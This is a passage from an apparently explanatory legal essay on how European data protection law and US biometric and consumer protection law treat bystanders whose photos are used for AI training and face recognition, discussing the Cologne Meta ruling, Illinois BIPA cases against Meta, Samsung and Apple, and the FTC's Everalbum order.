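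The judges are probably right that the caterer has little to fear from the model's output. Models rarely reproduce a training photo, though the chance rises with repetition, and she might appear in dozens of public pictures. Their argument that the photo was already public is weaker, because the guest made it public and the judges in effect held that decision against Anna. She has an interest in controlling her own picture even if no stranger ever sees it in a chatbot's answer. The Board lists control over one's data among the interests that count, and the judges acknowledged this interest too. The disagreement is about how much a loss of control should weigh when nothing visible follows from it, which the GDPR doesn't specify.

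### The ban on sensitive data

Sensitive data was a bigger obstacle for Meta. If the guest had captioned the party photo "One year sober, so proud of Anna," the post would contain health data about Anna. Article 9 of the GDPR bans processing such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a dataset as a whole and can't separate the sensitive items when it collects them, a single sensitive item makes processing the whole dataset unlawful, unless an exception applies. If one photo in a thousand reveals something sensitive, the chance that a set of 10,000 photos contains none is

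0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005,

so almost any useful training set would be off limits.

Meta relied on the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The judges accepted this for users who post about themselves, but not for Anna, because nobody can give up another person's protection. No other exception was available, so the ban should have applied. The judges avoided this result by holding that the ban needed "activation," meaning that Meta would have to leave out Anna's data only after she asked it to remove the data from the post or the training set.

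The idea comes from a 2019 Court of Justice judgment about search engines, which held that the ban applies to a search engine's operator only after the person concerned has asked for a review. The Cologne judges thought that a company that picks up sensitive data without looking for it is in a similar position. They distinguished the 2023 case, which concerned personalised advertising. They also argued that the lawmakers who wrote the EU's AI Act knew how much data generative AI needs, and would have created an exception if they had thought such training unlawful. But the lack of an exception is weak evidence, because lawmakers may have left the question to data protection law.

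The judges were not certain about this, and wrote that a court hearing the full case would have to consider referring the point to the Court of Justice. heise online took this as a sign that they intended to refer it themselves.

### Criticism and defence of the ruling

In *AI hot mess*, Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, criticized the judgment's evidence and reasoning. She spoke to two people who had attended the hearing, one of them from the consumer organisation's side. They told her that the judges relied on informal statements by a Meta manager in California. The judgment describes these statements as formal affirmations, which are punishable under German law if false. Pesch does not accuse the manager of lying, and she accepts that the judges could have considered informal statements, but she argues that they should have explained why they trusted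 them.

The night before the hearing, the Irish regulator published a one-page statement on the safeguards that Meta had adopted. According to Pesch's sources, the judges said they would probably have to agree with the regulator. Pesch objects that the statement cited no provision of the GDPR and that courts should reach their own view. The judgment presents the Hamburg authority as agreeing with much of Meta's case, but Pesch's sources remember its representative voicing serious concerns and announcing urgent measures, which the authority dropped after the ruling. The minutes of the six-hour hearing are only three pages long and don't settle which account is right.

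Pesch also argues that the judges misjudged the risk because they never mentioned Llama, the general-purpose model that Meta was training, and seemed not to know what it was for. That goes a little too far, because although the judges did not name Llama, they noted that an unforeseeable number of people would be able to use the model, and they treated memorization as a real risk. But they did not examine how likely it was that somebody would extract personal data from the model.

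Her criticism about bystanders is harder to answer, because Meta had no process that let people object to training on pictures of them in someone else's account. The Hamburg Data Protection Authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), published the day training began, also described the right to object as one for registered users.

Commercial law firms were more favourable. Freshfields (2025) called the dismissal convincing, and BDK Advokati published *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. Valentino Halim, a lawyer at Oppenhoff, told heise online that he welcomed the decision as business-friendly. But he found parts of the reasoning surprising and was unsure whether the Court of Justice would accept such a narrow reading of the ban. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable."

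The best defence of the ruling is practical, because Article 9, read literally, would make it unlawful to train almost any large model in Europe. The judges doubted that lawmakers wanted that. Most people would also struggle to name a harm that the caterer has suffered. But the court could have limited the rule in other ways, and the limit it chose protects only people who know they need to ask.

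### Does "ask first" survive Russmedia?

Six months later, the Court of Justice ruled that Russmedia should have checked the false advertisement for sensitive data before publishing it, when the woman did not know it existed. The two approaches are hard to reconcile. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, which would have been enough if the ban had applied only once she asked.

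Meta could still distinguish its case from *Russmedia*, because training does not publish anything, while *Russmedia* concerned a marketplace and an advertisement about one identifiable woman. Meta could also rely on the 2019 ruling on search engines. But search engines are a poor comparison on the point that matters most for Anna, which is how much a later request can achieve. A search engine can remove a link completely when someone asks. If Anna asks after training, Meta can delete the photo from the dataset but cannot reliably remove its influence from the model.

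Checks before training would also do less damage than checks before publication. The Hamburg authority worried that filters on private accounts would block lawful posts, but leaving a photo out of a training set doesn't block anyone's post. With the filter from the earlier example of 10 million photos, the company would leave out 109,400, or about 1.1 percent, and could probably replace them easily. It would still train on the 500 sensitive pictures that the filter missed. So *Russmedia* weakens the argument that a company may wait to be asked, but some rule is still needed for the sensitive data that even a careful company misses.

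### Too early, then too late

A second challenge failed before the court reached these questions. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on June 27, 2025, a month after the training had begun. On August 12 the judges dismissed the application as inadmissible for lack of urgency, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since April 14 and had waited 74 days to apply. Pesch objects that challenging a plan to train is different from challenging training already under way, and that Meta's information about the training kept changing. The ruling therefore does not support Meta's legal arguments, though it did not stop the training.

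The delay matters because even if Anna wins her case and the training is found unlawful, the finished model might stay in use. According to the EDPB, if a company can show that a model is anonymous and that its use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, even if the training broke the law. To count as anonymous, a model must carry only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or get that data through ordinary queries. If the model still holds personal data, regulators have to decide case by case how far the original violation affects its later use. Another company that adopts the model should check how the developer obtained its data.

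### The Irish regulator and private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of Meta and many other technology companies because their European headquarters are there. After the regulator raised concerns in 2024, Meta postponed its AI training plan. By May 2025 Meta had changed its safeguards in response to the regulator's recommendations, and the regulator let the training proceed. According to Pesch's summary, the regulator stated the night before the Cologne hearing that Meta could train lawfully if it put certain measures in place. The regulator also told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether the measures worked.

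The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes this way of working. Companies consult the regulator voluntarily, usually before they launch a product, and the regulator tries to influence the design. It dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Its observations on AI have sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on people other than the user. This approach can stop a bad design before the product takes in any photos. But it depends on conversations between companies and officials, and nobody in the caterer's position takes part.

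The regulator was much firmer about private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (December 4, 2026), the Data Protection Commission said that several companies had planned to train models on data that their AI agents and similar tools extracted from private messages. After what it called extensive engagement, the companies committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on "users and non-users" and a breach of the GDPR. It noted that people who write to somebody with an AI agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages.

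Suppose the guest sends the party photo to her friends in a private chat, and one of them connects an agent to his messages. The agent can now see Anna, the caterer and everyone's comments. In the regulator's view, the company may not train on any of it, even if the friend agreed. This is a better result for Anna than the one in Cologne, because she doesn't have to know about the agent or ask for anything.

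Meta's objection form shows why the friend's agreement matters. In September 2025, Pesch found that Meta promised in the form not to train on private messages unless someone in the chat shared them with its AI. A single member of a group chat could therefore have made everybody's photos available for training. The December statement names no companies, so it is unclear whether Meta is among those that gave commitments.

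The statement covers only training, so the friend's agent can still use the photo to answer his questions, although the regulator is still examining other problems with agents. The statement lists email and direct messaging as examples of private communications, but does not mention photo libraries or pictures that users attach to a chatbot. A private album seems just as private as a chat, but the regulator has not yet said so publicly. On sensitive data, the regulator insisted that companies may train only in full compliance with the GDPR, and several companies promised not to use such data at all. It did not address whether the person concerned must ask first. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, which helps the guest more than the caterer.

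### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes two changes to the GDPR that would affect bystanders. One, a new Article 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, provided they pass the balancing test, and would give people an unconditional right to object. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this article. The rejection makes little difference to the caterer, because she can't object to the use of a photo she doesn't know exists.

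The other change, a new Article 9(2)(k), would create an exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set. Companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data, and erase any they found. If erasing it took disproportionate effort, they would have to protect it and keep it out of the model's output. The Council wants to limit the exception to data that remains by accident, and to let companies keep it only if erasure is impossible or manifestly disproportionate. The Council also wants companies to check their safeguards regularly and document the results. Companies would still need a legal basis, so they would still have to pass the balancing test.

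The proposal would protect Anna better than the Cologne ruling in one respect. In the example of 10 million photos, the Cologne judges would let a company train on all 10,000 sensitive pictures until somebody complained. Under the proposal, the company would have to remove the 9,500 that its filter found and could keep the other 500 only if finding them took too much effort. The strict reading of Article 9 would still make the whole set unlawful.

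Much would depend on what counts as too much effort, which the proposal doesn't define. If employees spent two seconds on each of the remaining 9.9 million photos, the work would take about 5,500 hours, or roughly three years for one person. A large company could afford that. Checking a billion photos at the same speed would take about 300 people working for a year. A court might reasonably call that disproportionate, but it would then be easier to justify leaving sensitive data in a bigger dataset than in a smaller one.

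By mid-2026 the EU's institutions had agreed on the package's amendments to the AI Act but had not reached political agreement on its changes to the GDPR.

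## Do American biometric laws protect people who never used the service?

European judges and regulators have mostly argued about when a company may use a bystander's photo without asking, but Illinois requires a company to ask before it measures someone's face. A person whose face it measured without asking can sue for $1,000 or more. The text of the law gives the caterer this right, although she has no account. But American courts have limited the law to measurements that can identify someone and that the company controls, and measurements of people like her are the most likely to fall outside those limits.

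### What the Illinois law requires

The findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) mention finger scans at grocery stores, gas stations and school cafeterias. Lawmakers reasoned that a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint. They seem to have been thinking more of customers at a till, who can sign a form, than of people in the background of a stranger's photo.

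BIPA protects biometric identifiers, which are retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects biometric information, which is anything based on an identifier that a company uses to identify an individual. Photographs and physical descriptions, such as height or hair colour, are not biometric identifiers. The law's duties begin when software scans the geometry of a face, so a service can store the party photo, or have an assistant describe the caterer's clothes, without breaking it.

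Section 15(b) lists what a company must do before it collects biometric data:

1. It must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data.
2. It must tell the person in writing why, and for how long.
3. It must get a written release, which can be an electronic signature.

A legally authorized representative can receive the notice and sign for someone else, so Anna could do this for her daughter. Section 15(a) requires companies that possess biometric data to publish a policy for destroying it once they have achieved the original purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with them, whichever comes first. The caterer has never interacted with the photo service, so it is unclear when her three years would start.

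Under Illinois's biometric privacy law, a person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or her actual losses if greater, plus legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that she doesn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Lawyers have filed thousands of cases since 2015, according to Cities 92.9, mostly against employers that scanned workers' fingerprints or faces.

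### Scans made from photographs

Photo-sorting companies first argued that BIPA's exclusion of photographs protected them. The law also excludes information derived from excluded items, so a face template computed from a photograph might be neither a biometric identifier nor biometric information.

The digital scrapbook company Shutterfly made a version of this argument in *Monroy v. Shutterfly*, adding that BIPA applied only to scans of people who were physically present. Shutterfly had asked its customers for permission to scan faces, but the man who sued had never used the service and claimed that the company had added his face to its database. In September 2017, Judge Joan Gottschall let his case proceed because the law protects face geometry, as Roberts (2017) reported in *Judge Says Customers Can Sue Over Face Scans*.

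Earlier that year, Judge Edmond Chang had also refused to dismiss *Rivera v. Google*, a suit over face scans in Google Photos. He defined a biometric identifier as a "biology-based set of measurements" that can be used to identify a person. By that definition, it shouldn't matter whether the software measured a live face or a picture of one. The companies' reading would also have left faces with little protection, since face scanners generally work from camera images.

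Both rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's account is true, so neither established that a company had broken the law. *Rivera* ended in December 2018 because the plaintiffs lacked an injury concrete enough for a federal court to hear the case, a requirement called standing. Illinois state courts don't apply the federal test, so a non-user with no obvious injury may do better there. But companies can often move large class actions to federal court, as Apple and Samsung did.

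### *Zellmer v. Meta*

Clayton Zellmer brought the leading case about non-users. Facebook users had already sued over the Tag Suggestions feature, but Zellmer sued separately and tried to represent people in Illinois who had no account. He argued that Facebook should have got his written consent before computing face signatures from photos of him, and should have published a policy on how long it kept data about non-users.

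Judge James Donato, who had also handled the users' case, rejected the consent claim in March 2022. He called it "patently unreasonable" to require Facebook to notify total strangers and get their consent. He reasoned that Facebook could not ask everyone who happened to appear in a photo, so it would have to drop the feature everywhere to avoid breaking Illinois law. He also relied on the Illinois Supreme Court's statement that BIPA should not place extraordinary burdens on businesses.

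In June 2024, a federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld Donato's result but rejected his reasoning. Nelson wrote for the court that Section 15(b) applies to the data of "a person" or "a customer", so it must protect people who are not customers. Illinois courts apply a law's clear wording even when the consequences are harsh or absurd. A company that collects a non-user's biometric data without consent therefore breaks the law, even if asking would have been difficult.

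Zellmer lost anyway, because the judges held that a face signature is not biometric data under BIPA. They reasoned that "identifier" ordinarily means something that identifies, that everything on the statute's list is unique to a person, and that other definitions in BIPA also depend on identification. A scan of face geometry is on the list, but on this reading BIPA covers it only if it can identify someone.

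A product manager at Facebook had stated that the signatures revealed nothing about the shape of a face and that non-users were anonymous to the company. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict a person's age and gender, and that Facebook recorded where in the photo the face was, which gave its dimensions. The judges rejected these arguments because knowing somebody's gender only halves the number of people it could be, and Facebook's signatures had matched Zellmer to a woman. They decided that no factual dispute required a trial.

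His claim about the missing policy also failed. A company owes the public as a whole a duty to publish one, and he had not shown that the lack of one harmed him in particular. The judges did not decide whether computing a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it.

Under this ruling, a non-user has the same right as a user to be asked for consent, but must show that the company could identify them from the data. This is hardest to show for people the company knows nothing about, and Donato thought it could not ask those people.

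### Does a face signature identify anyone?

In *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, a post on his Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman criticized the decision. He thinks the judges confused data that identifies a person with data that *can be used* to identify a person, the definition Chang gave in *Rivera*. Companies routinely combine datasets. For example, Facebook could combine a stranger's face signature with the photo's caption, which might name the stranger. Goldman warns that very little biometric data will qualify if it must identify somebody entirely on its own.

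He also points out that the judges rejected Donato's worry about the burden on Facebook and then relied on it themselves. They wrote that their reading would keep Meta from having to choose between abandoning services and risking perpetual liability.

The weakness in the reasoning is easier to see with fingerprints, which are also on BIPA's list. A print on a glass identifies somebody only when an investigator matches it to a print on file. Facebook's signatures worked the same way. Facebook could have matched Anna's signature to her name if it held a template of her, but it would have found no match for the caterer's. So whether a signature could identify someone depended on what else Facebook had stored, and Facebook could have changed that.

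According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the court relied in its opinion partly on the fact that nobody could reverse-engineer a signature, but a service can match the caterer's face without doing that.

There is still a good case for the result. BIPA's findings are mainly about the theft of data that a person can never change, and a face signature that exists for a fraction of a second is very hard to steal. Facebook kept no biometric record of Zellmer, so it could not use stored signatures to follow him from one photo to the next. Zellmer also had to produce evidence that the signatures could identify him, and his evidence was thin. The judges limited their conclusion to the evidence in this case, so a future plaintiff with a better expert might show that a service could link a stranger's face across uploads.

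The court did not rest its decision on the deletion of strangers' templates, so a company could try to use the ruling to defend templates that it keeps. A ruling based on deletion would have encouraged companies to delete such templates immediately. *Biometric Identifiers Must Identify*, an analysis by Perkins Coie, a law firm that defends companies in such cases, lists open questions, including whether identifying someone requires a name and whether data falls outside the law if linking it to a person would take a lot of engineering.

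Other courts have taken different approaches. In July 2024 Judge Lindsay Jenkins ruled that Samsung's photo app could recognize faces but not identify individuals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Avoids BIPA Suit Over Photo Gallery Facial Recognition* (2024). Judge Nancy Rosenstengel took a view closer to Goldman's in June 2026, when she certified the class action against Apple. She noted that Apple knows its device users' names and email addresses, so the court could consider whether Apple can identify them from their faceprints, alone or combined with that information.

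Rosenstengel's approach helps device owners much more than the people in their photos. Apple has an account for the guest and can compare it with her pictures. Even if the caterer has her own iPhone and Apple account, nothing in the guest's library connects that account to the woman in the doorway.

### Templates that stay on the phone

The other limit concerns who controls the data. A phone maker may never receive the face templates its devices compute. Illinois courts define possession as controlling something or having it at one's disposal, and the state's Supreme Court has said that collecting, capturing or obtaining biometric data also means gaining control of it.

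In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), the plaintiffs objected to Touch ID and Face ID, which unlock Apple's devices with a fingerprint or a face. An Illinois appeals court held that Apple had only supplied the tools, and that users had captured their own data with them. Users could also turn the features off and delete the data, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Apple stored it on its servers.

On August 7, 2026, a federal appeals court in Chicago extended this reasoning to photos of other people in *G.T. v. Samsung*. The Gallery app on Samsung phones automatically groups pictures by face. The plaintiffs complained that users couldn't turn this off and that Samsung alone decided how the phone stored the face templates. The opinion, reproduced on FindLaw as *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America, Incorporated*, compares the app to a camera lucida, a drawing aid that uses a prism to project an image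 onto paper. The court reasoned that an artist using one may collect people's features, but the manufacturer doesn't control the drawings.

The judges found no plausible claim that the templates left the phones, or that Samsung could open, change or use them. They rejected the plaintiffs' argument that because users could back up photos to Samsung's cloud, the templates had probably gone there too. They also gave no weight to a line in Samsung's privacy policy stating that the company may collect biometrics. They acknowledged that companies know far more about their own systems than customers do, but still required the plaintiffs to provide specific facts before they could demand internal documents.

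*Barnett* was about people who scanned their own fingers and faces. The *Samsung* judges applied its reasoning to pictures of "friends, family, and other passersby", but did not discuss whether it matters that these people had not chosen to use the tool. Unlike the guest, who chose a phone with a photo app, the caterer made no choice, and a ruling that the user collected the data doesn't show that the caterer agreed to it.

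If the user is the one who collects, the guest may have a problem of her own. BIPA applies to any "private entity", and its definition includes individuals. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exemption for households. Read literally, the guest should have got a written release from all eight people before her phone grouped their faces, and could owe them

8 × $1,000 = $8,000

for a single party photo. A court would probably avoid that result. The *Samsung* judges wrote that templates on a personal device were far from the statute's "heartland", which they illustrated with employers and an amusement park that took fingerprints. But their reasoning leaves the caterer with no company to sue, and nobody would expect her to sue the guest.

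The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026), advises companies to design products so that templates never leave the device and the company can't access them. It also notes that the ruling binds only federal courts in the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois and two neighbouring states. But an Illinois appeals court reasoned similarly in a 2026 case about workplace time clocks, described by Argentine, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw. The court held that a staffing agency with a minor administrative role was not liable, because BIPA requires actual acquisition or control.

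Companies that follow Mayer Brown's advice will help the caterer somewhat by leaving her three evenings unconnected, but she loses the right to sue them. The *Samsung* rule's weakness is that it depends on facts about the product that outsiders can rarely check.

### Apple's encrypted copies

The suit over Apple's Photos app began in 2020. The plaintiffs allege that some face templates have gone to Apple's servers. Apple's main argument at the time was that users owned the devices and could erase anything on them. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Apple In 'Faceprint' Battle*, Apple added that "only the plaintiffs know the identities of the people in their photos". Judge Rosenstengel rejected Apple's defense for the time being because the plaintiffs had alleged that only Apple could open the database of faces. In 2021 she found that they had adequately alleged "complete and exclusive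 control" by Apple.

The *Samsung* judges cited a 2021 decision as an example of the approach they declined to follow. Less than three weeks later, Apple told the judge who wrote that decision that it could not have broken the law, because it fully encrypts the face data that leaves a device. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that Photos differed fundamentally from unlocking a phone with one's own face, as Swift (2026) reported in *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case*.

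In her order of September 30, she held that Apple controls the data it syncs to its servers, even though the data is encrypted, and left for trial whether it controls the data on the devices. The trial will also have to settle whether Apple's templates are scans of face geometry and whether they can identify a person. According to Rijo, nobody disputes that Apple neither gave notice to any Illinois user nor got written consent. She also refused the plaintiffs' request to find Apple liable without a trial.

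Treating the power to lock, move or delete data as control makes sense if the aim is to make somebody responsible for it, since a company can have some control over data it can't read. But BIPA was meant to prevent misuse of a face or fingerprint, and a company that can't read a template can't match it. If the order survives an appeal, companies will have a reason to keep even well-encrypted templates off their servers, and users may no longer have the same albums on every device.

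The claim about templates on the devices looks weaker, because any appeal would go to the circuit that decided *Samsung*. But the Apple plaintiffs have had years to gather evidence about how Photos works, while the *Samsung* plaintiffs lost before they could see any of Samsung's documents. The Apple plaintiffs might prove a degree of control over the device that the *Samsung* plaintiffs could only suggest.

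### The people in the Apple classes

A class action covers only the people who fit the court's definition. 9to5Mac reproduces the definitions of the three Apple classes, which all require members to own the device as well as appear in its photos.

| Class | Who belongs to it | After the September order |
|---|---|---|
| Local Device Class | Illinois citizens whose own Apple device put a picture of them in a People album since September 2016 | Control of the templates is a question for trial |
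| iCloud Subclass | Those whose album was labelled with their own name or another identifier, and who stored photos in iCloud | Apparently removed, since Rijo reports that the judge dropped a class whose claim rested only on cropped photos |
| iCloud Faceprint Subclass | Those with newer software and a large iCloud library since March 2025 | Apple controls the synced templates, but other questions remain for trial |

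The guest is in the class if her phone put pictures of herself in an album. Anna and the caterer may be in it because of their own iPhones and selfies, but neither can claim anything for the templates on the guest's phone. Anna's daughter is not in the class if she has no device, no matter how many phones have grouped pictures of her.

The original complaint, quoted in a court filing by Apple (2020), covered people whose faces appeared in photos on "their own Apple Devices". Andrew Schlichter, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, told *The Times* that Apple had created faceprints of people in photos, "including children", Cult of Mac reports. Under that definition, most of those children would get no money if he won.

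The plaintiffs had practical reasons to define the classes this way. The court can find members through Apple's customer lists, iCloud records and the users' own declarations, according to MLex's *In US privacy case over Apple Photo app, plaintiffs win class certification* (2026). No list exists of the people in other people's photos, and making one would require the face matching that the suit is about. The *Samsung* plaintiffs proposed a broader class, open to any Illinois resident whose biometric data Samsung had obtained, though everyone who brought the case owned a device. The judges dismissed the case without having to decide whether a class of people in other users' photos was workable.

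### How much a violation costs

The plaintiffs estimate that the Apple classes include as many as 6.5 million people. If Apple owed each of them for one violation, the total would be

6.5 million × $1,000 = $6.5 billion

if Apple was negligent, and

6.5 million × $5,000 = $32.5 billion

if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Apple broke the law, and companies usually settle such cases for far less. If they succeeded only on the synced templates, the class would shrink to about 2.6 million people, by Cult of Mac's estimate, and the range would fall to between $2.6 billion and $13 billion. Apple asked the federal appeals court in Chicago for permission to appeal against the class certification immediately, but the court refused, according to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*.

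These totals would once have been much higher. The Illinois Supreme Court had interpreted BIPA as allowing a claim for every scan. Suppose Photos had scanned 40 pictures of each class member. At $1,000 a scan, Apple would have owed at least

6.5 million × 40 × $1,000 = $260 billion.

Under an August 2024 amendment to BIPA, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits one violation, and that person can recover for it at most once. A similar limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient. The amendment does not mention the duty to publish a retention policy, so plaintiffs might try to claim separately for breaches of that duty.

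The Apple case was four years old by then. In 2026 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that the amendment also applies to cases that were pending when it passed, Cities 92.9 reports. The federal court was predicting how Illinois's highest court would interpret a state law, so the state court could still disagree.

Under the amendment, a company that scanned the caterer's face at three parties owes her for one violation instead of three. But the change weakens the argument that including bystanders would ruin a company. Illinois has fewer than 13 million residents, about twice the number in the Apple classes. If a company has to pay each person only once, adding everybody who appears in anyone's photos could at most roughly double its liability, leaving aside people who have moved out of the state. When every scan counted as a separate violation, adding them could have multiplied its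 liability many times over.

### Who has been paid

Facebook settled its users' case over Tag Suggestions for $650 million in 2021, and Google paid $100 million over claims about its photo services, according to Techlicious. Instagram's parent company separately settled claims about its users' biometric data for $68.5 million, 9to5Mac reports.

The class in the Facebook case consisted of "users of Facebook", in the words of the Ninth Circuit (2019), which upheld its certification. Fortune (2019) described the class as Illinois users since 2011 whose photos Facebook had collected in a database. It excluded people who had never joined Facebook, so Zellmer had to bring his own case. Limiting the class to users was not arbitrary, because Facebook had stored templates only for them, but it meant that a friend with an account could be paid for photos in which Zellmer stood next to him. The suit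 against Clearview included people who had never dealt with the company, but the appeals court threw out the settlement and called its benefits "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

Outside Illinois, the caterer's protection depends on whether the state has a similar law and who can enforce it. In 2017 Texas was the only other state with one, and Chris Dore, a lawyer for the Facebook plaintiffs, told Roberts that it lacked meaningful enforcement measures. Companies did not ignore it, though, and Meta withdrew photo filters in Texas as well as Illinois in 2022.

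## Does reusing photos for AI training need fresh consent in the United States?

The state biometric laws apply when a company measures a face, but a company can train a model on a photo without measuring the faces in it. No general federal law makes a company ask again before it trains on photos it already holds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act if the company breaks a promise about those photos. It did so in 2021 against the company behind Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed.

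### How Ever's albums became a face recognition product

In February 2017, Everalbum, the company behind Ever, launched Friends, a feature that grouped each user's photos by face and that users couldn't turn off at first. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Everalbum then took millions of faces from users' photos between September 2017 and August 2019, combined them with faces from public datasets, and built four datasets for developing its own face recognition software. It discarded the software from the first two. It used the software from the fourth in the app and in Paravision, a product it offered to businesses for security, access control and payments. Everalbum didn't give those businesses any photos, but its users' photos had helped improve the software it offered them. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

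Everalbum chose faces that were sharp, large enough, and tagged as the same person in a minimum number of pictures. If the party guest had used Ever, Everalbum would probably have chosen Anna's face, because the guest photographs her often and has tagged her by name, but not the caterer's. This kind of training therefore mainly uses the faces of the uploader's friends and family.

For the third dataset, Everalbum left out photos from users whose internet addresses suggested that they lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or the European Union. This did not protect people from those places who appeared in other users' photos, a gap that also exists when companies withhold features in some regions.

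From July 2018, Everalbum's help page told users that turning on face recognition meant they had "the approval of everyone featured in your photos and videos." The FTC quoted this sentence but did not charge the company with lacking that approval.

### What the FTC charged and what it ordered

Both FTC charges were about deceiving users. Everalbum had indicated that face recognition was off unless users turned it on, but it was on by default for most of them. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them indefinitely. The FTC did not treat the training itself as a violation. Under this theory, a company that clearly announced its training plans and kept to them would not have deceived anyone. The theory also doesn't cover Anna or the caterer, because nobody had promised them anything.

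The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The caterer could hardly have avoided being in the dataset, but it would be harder for the FTC to show that training on her picture injured her substantially.

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to delete every model developed even partly from faces in Ever users' photos, and required it to swear to the FTC that it had done so. Everalbum also had to delete face templates that users hadn't agreed to. Before training another face recognition model on users' photos, it had to explain its purposes outside its privacy policy and get express consent. But that consent had to come from the "User", defined as someone who has downloaded or used the company's software. Everalbum could therefore train on a bystander's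 face again if the user who uploaded the photo agreed. The commissioners approved the final order by four votes to none, according to the FTC.

Deleting the model still helped Anna by removing any influence her pictures had on the software, which no cheaper method does reliably. She didn't have to find out about the training or prove that she was in the dataset. The order even covered the model trained on the fourth dataset, which contained only photos from people who had turned on face recognition. But Anna would have received no notice or money, and the company could build a new model from other people's pictures.

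In his statement in the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), Commissioner Rohit Chopra welcomed the order because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Earlier settlements had let Google, YouTube and Facebook keep technology they had improved with improperly obtained data. Chopra regretted that the FTC couldn't fine a company for a first violation of this kind. He also noted that Everalbum had taken more care in the states with biometric laws, and urged Congress not to override such laws. A separate Illinois class action over Ever's photos settled in February 2021, according to the law firm Weil.

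### Whether the FTC still deletes models

Perkins Coie called the Everalbum order the first it knew of that made a company delete algorithms as well as data. Legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend traces the remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. He also lists orders against Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast between 2022 and 2024, according to a review of his article on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site.

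Wilf-Townsend sees benefits in the remedy but warns that its consequences can be out of proportion to the violation. Suppose a general model cost $100 million to train and a company obtained one in a thousand of its training photos unlawfully. Deleting the model would cost the company the full $100 million, while a proportionate share of the cost would be

$100 million × 0.001 = $100,000.

A regulator might reasonably hesitate to order the first, but the second would barely deter a large company. The Everalbum case was easier because the company's software was built to recognize faces, and it had taken millions of faces from its users' photos.

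On March 30, 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had allegedly violated its own privacy policy by giving nearly three million users' photos, along with location and demographic data, to the face recognition company Clarifai (PPC Land, 2026). The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting how it handles personal data but includes no fine. Clarifai, which had been able to use the photos since receiving them in 2014, was not accused of wrongdoing. In April, it told the FTC that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026).

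### Family pictures in research datasets

Chopra's statement also cites *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill and Aaron Krolik about the MegaFace dataset. University of Washington researchers built MegaFace to test and train face recognition. It showed nearly 700,000 people, many of them in ordinary family pictures. The pictures came from a collection of about 100 million photos and videos posted on Flickr under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work without asking each time. In 2019 IBM took about a million pictures from the same collection for Diversity in Faces, a dataset with measurements of each face. IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for different groups of people.

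A Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright but not the privacy of the people in the picture, because the photographer has no right to waive their privacy for them. Even if the guest licensed the party photo to everyone, that would not settle whether anyone may measure Anna's face.

Illinois residents whose pictures were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM and several companies that had obtained it. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for Amazon and Microsoft because their conduct had not taken place mainly in Illinois, as the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires. A caterer who lives and works in Chicago could lose for the same reason if a company downloads her picture in another state.

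### Photobucket's old albums

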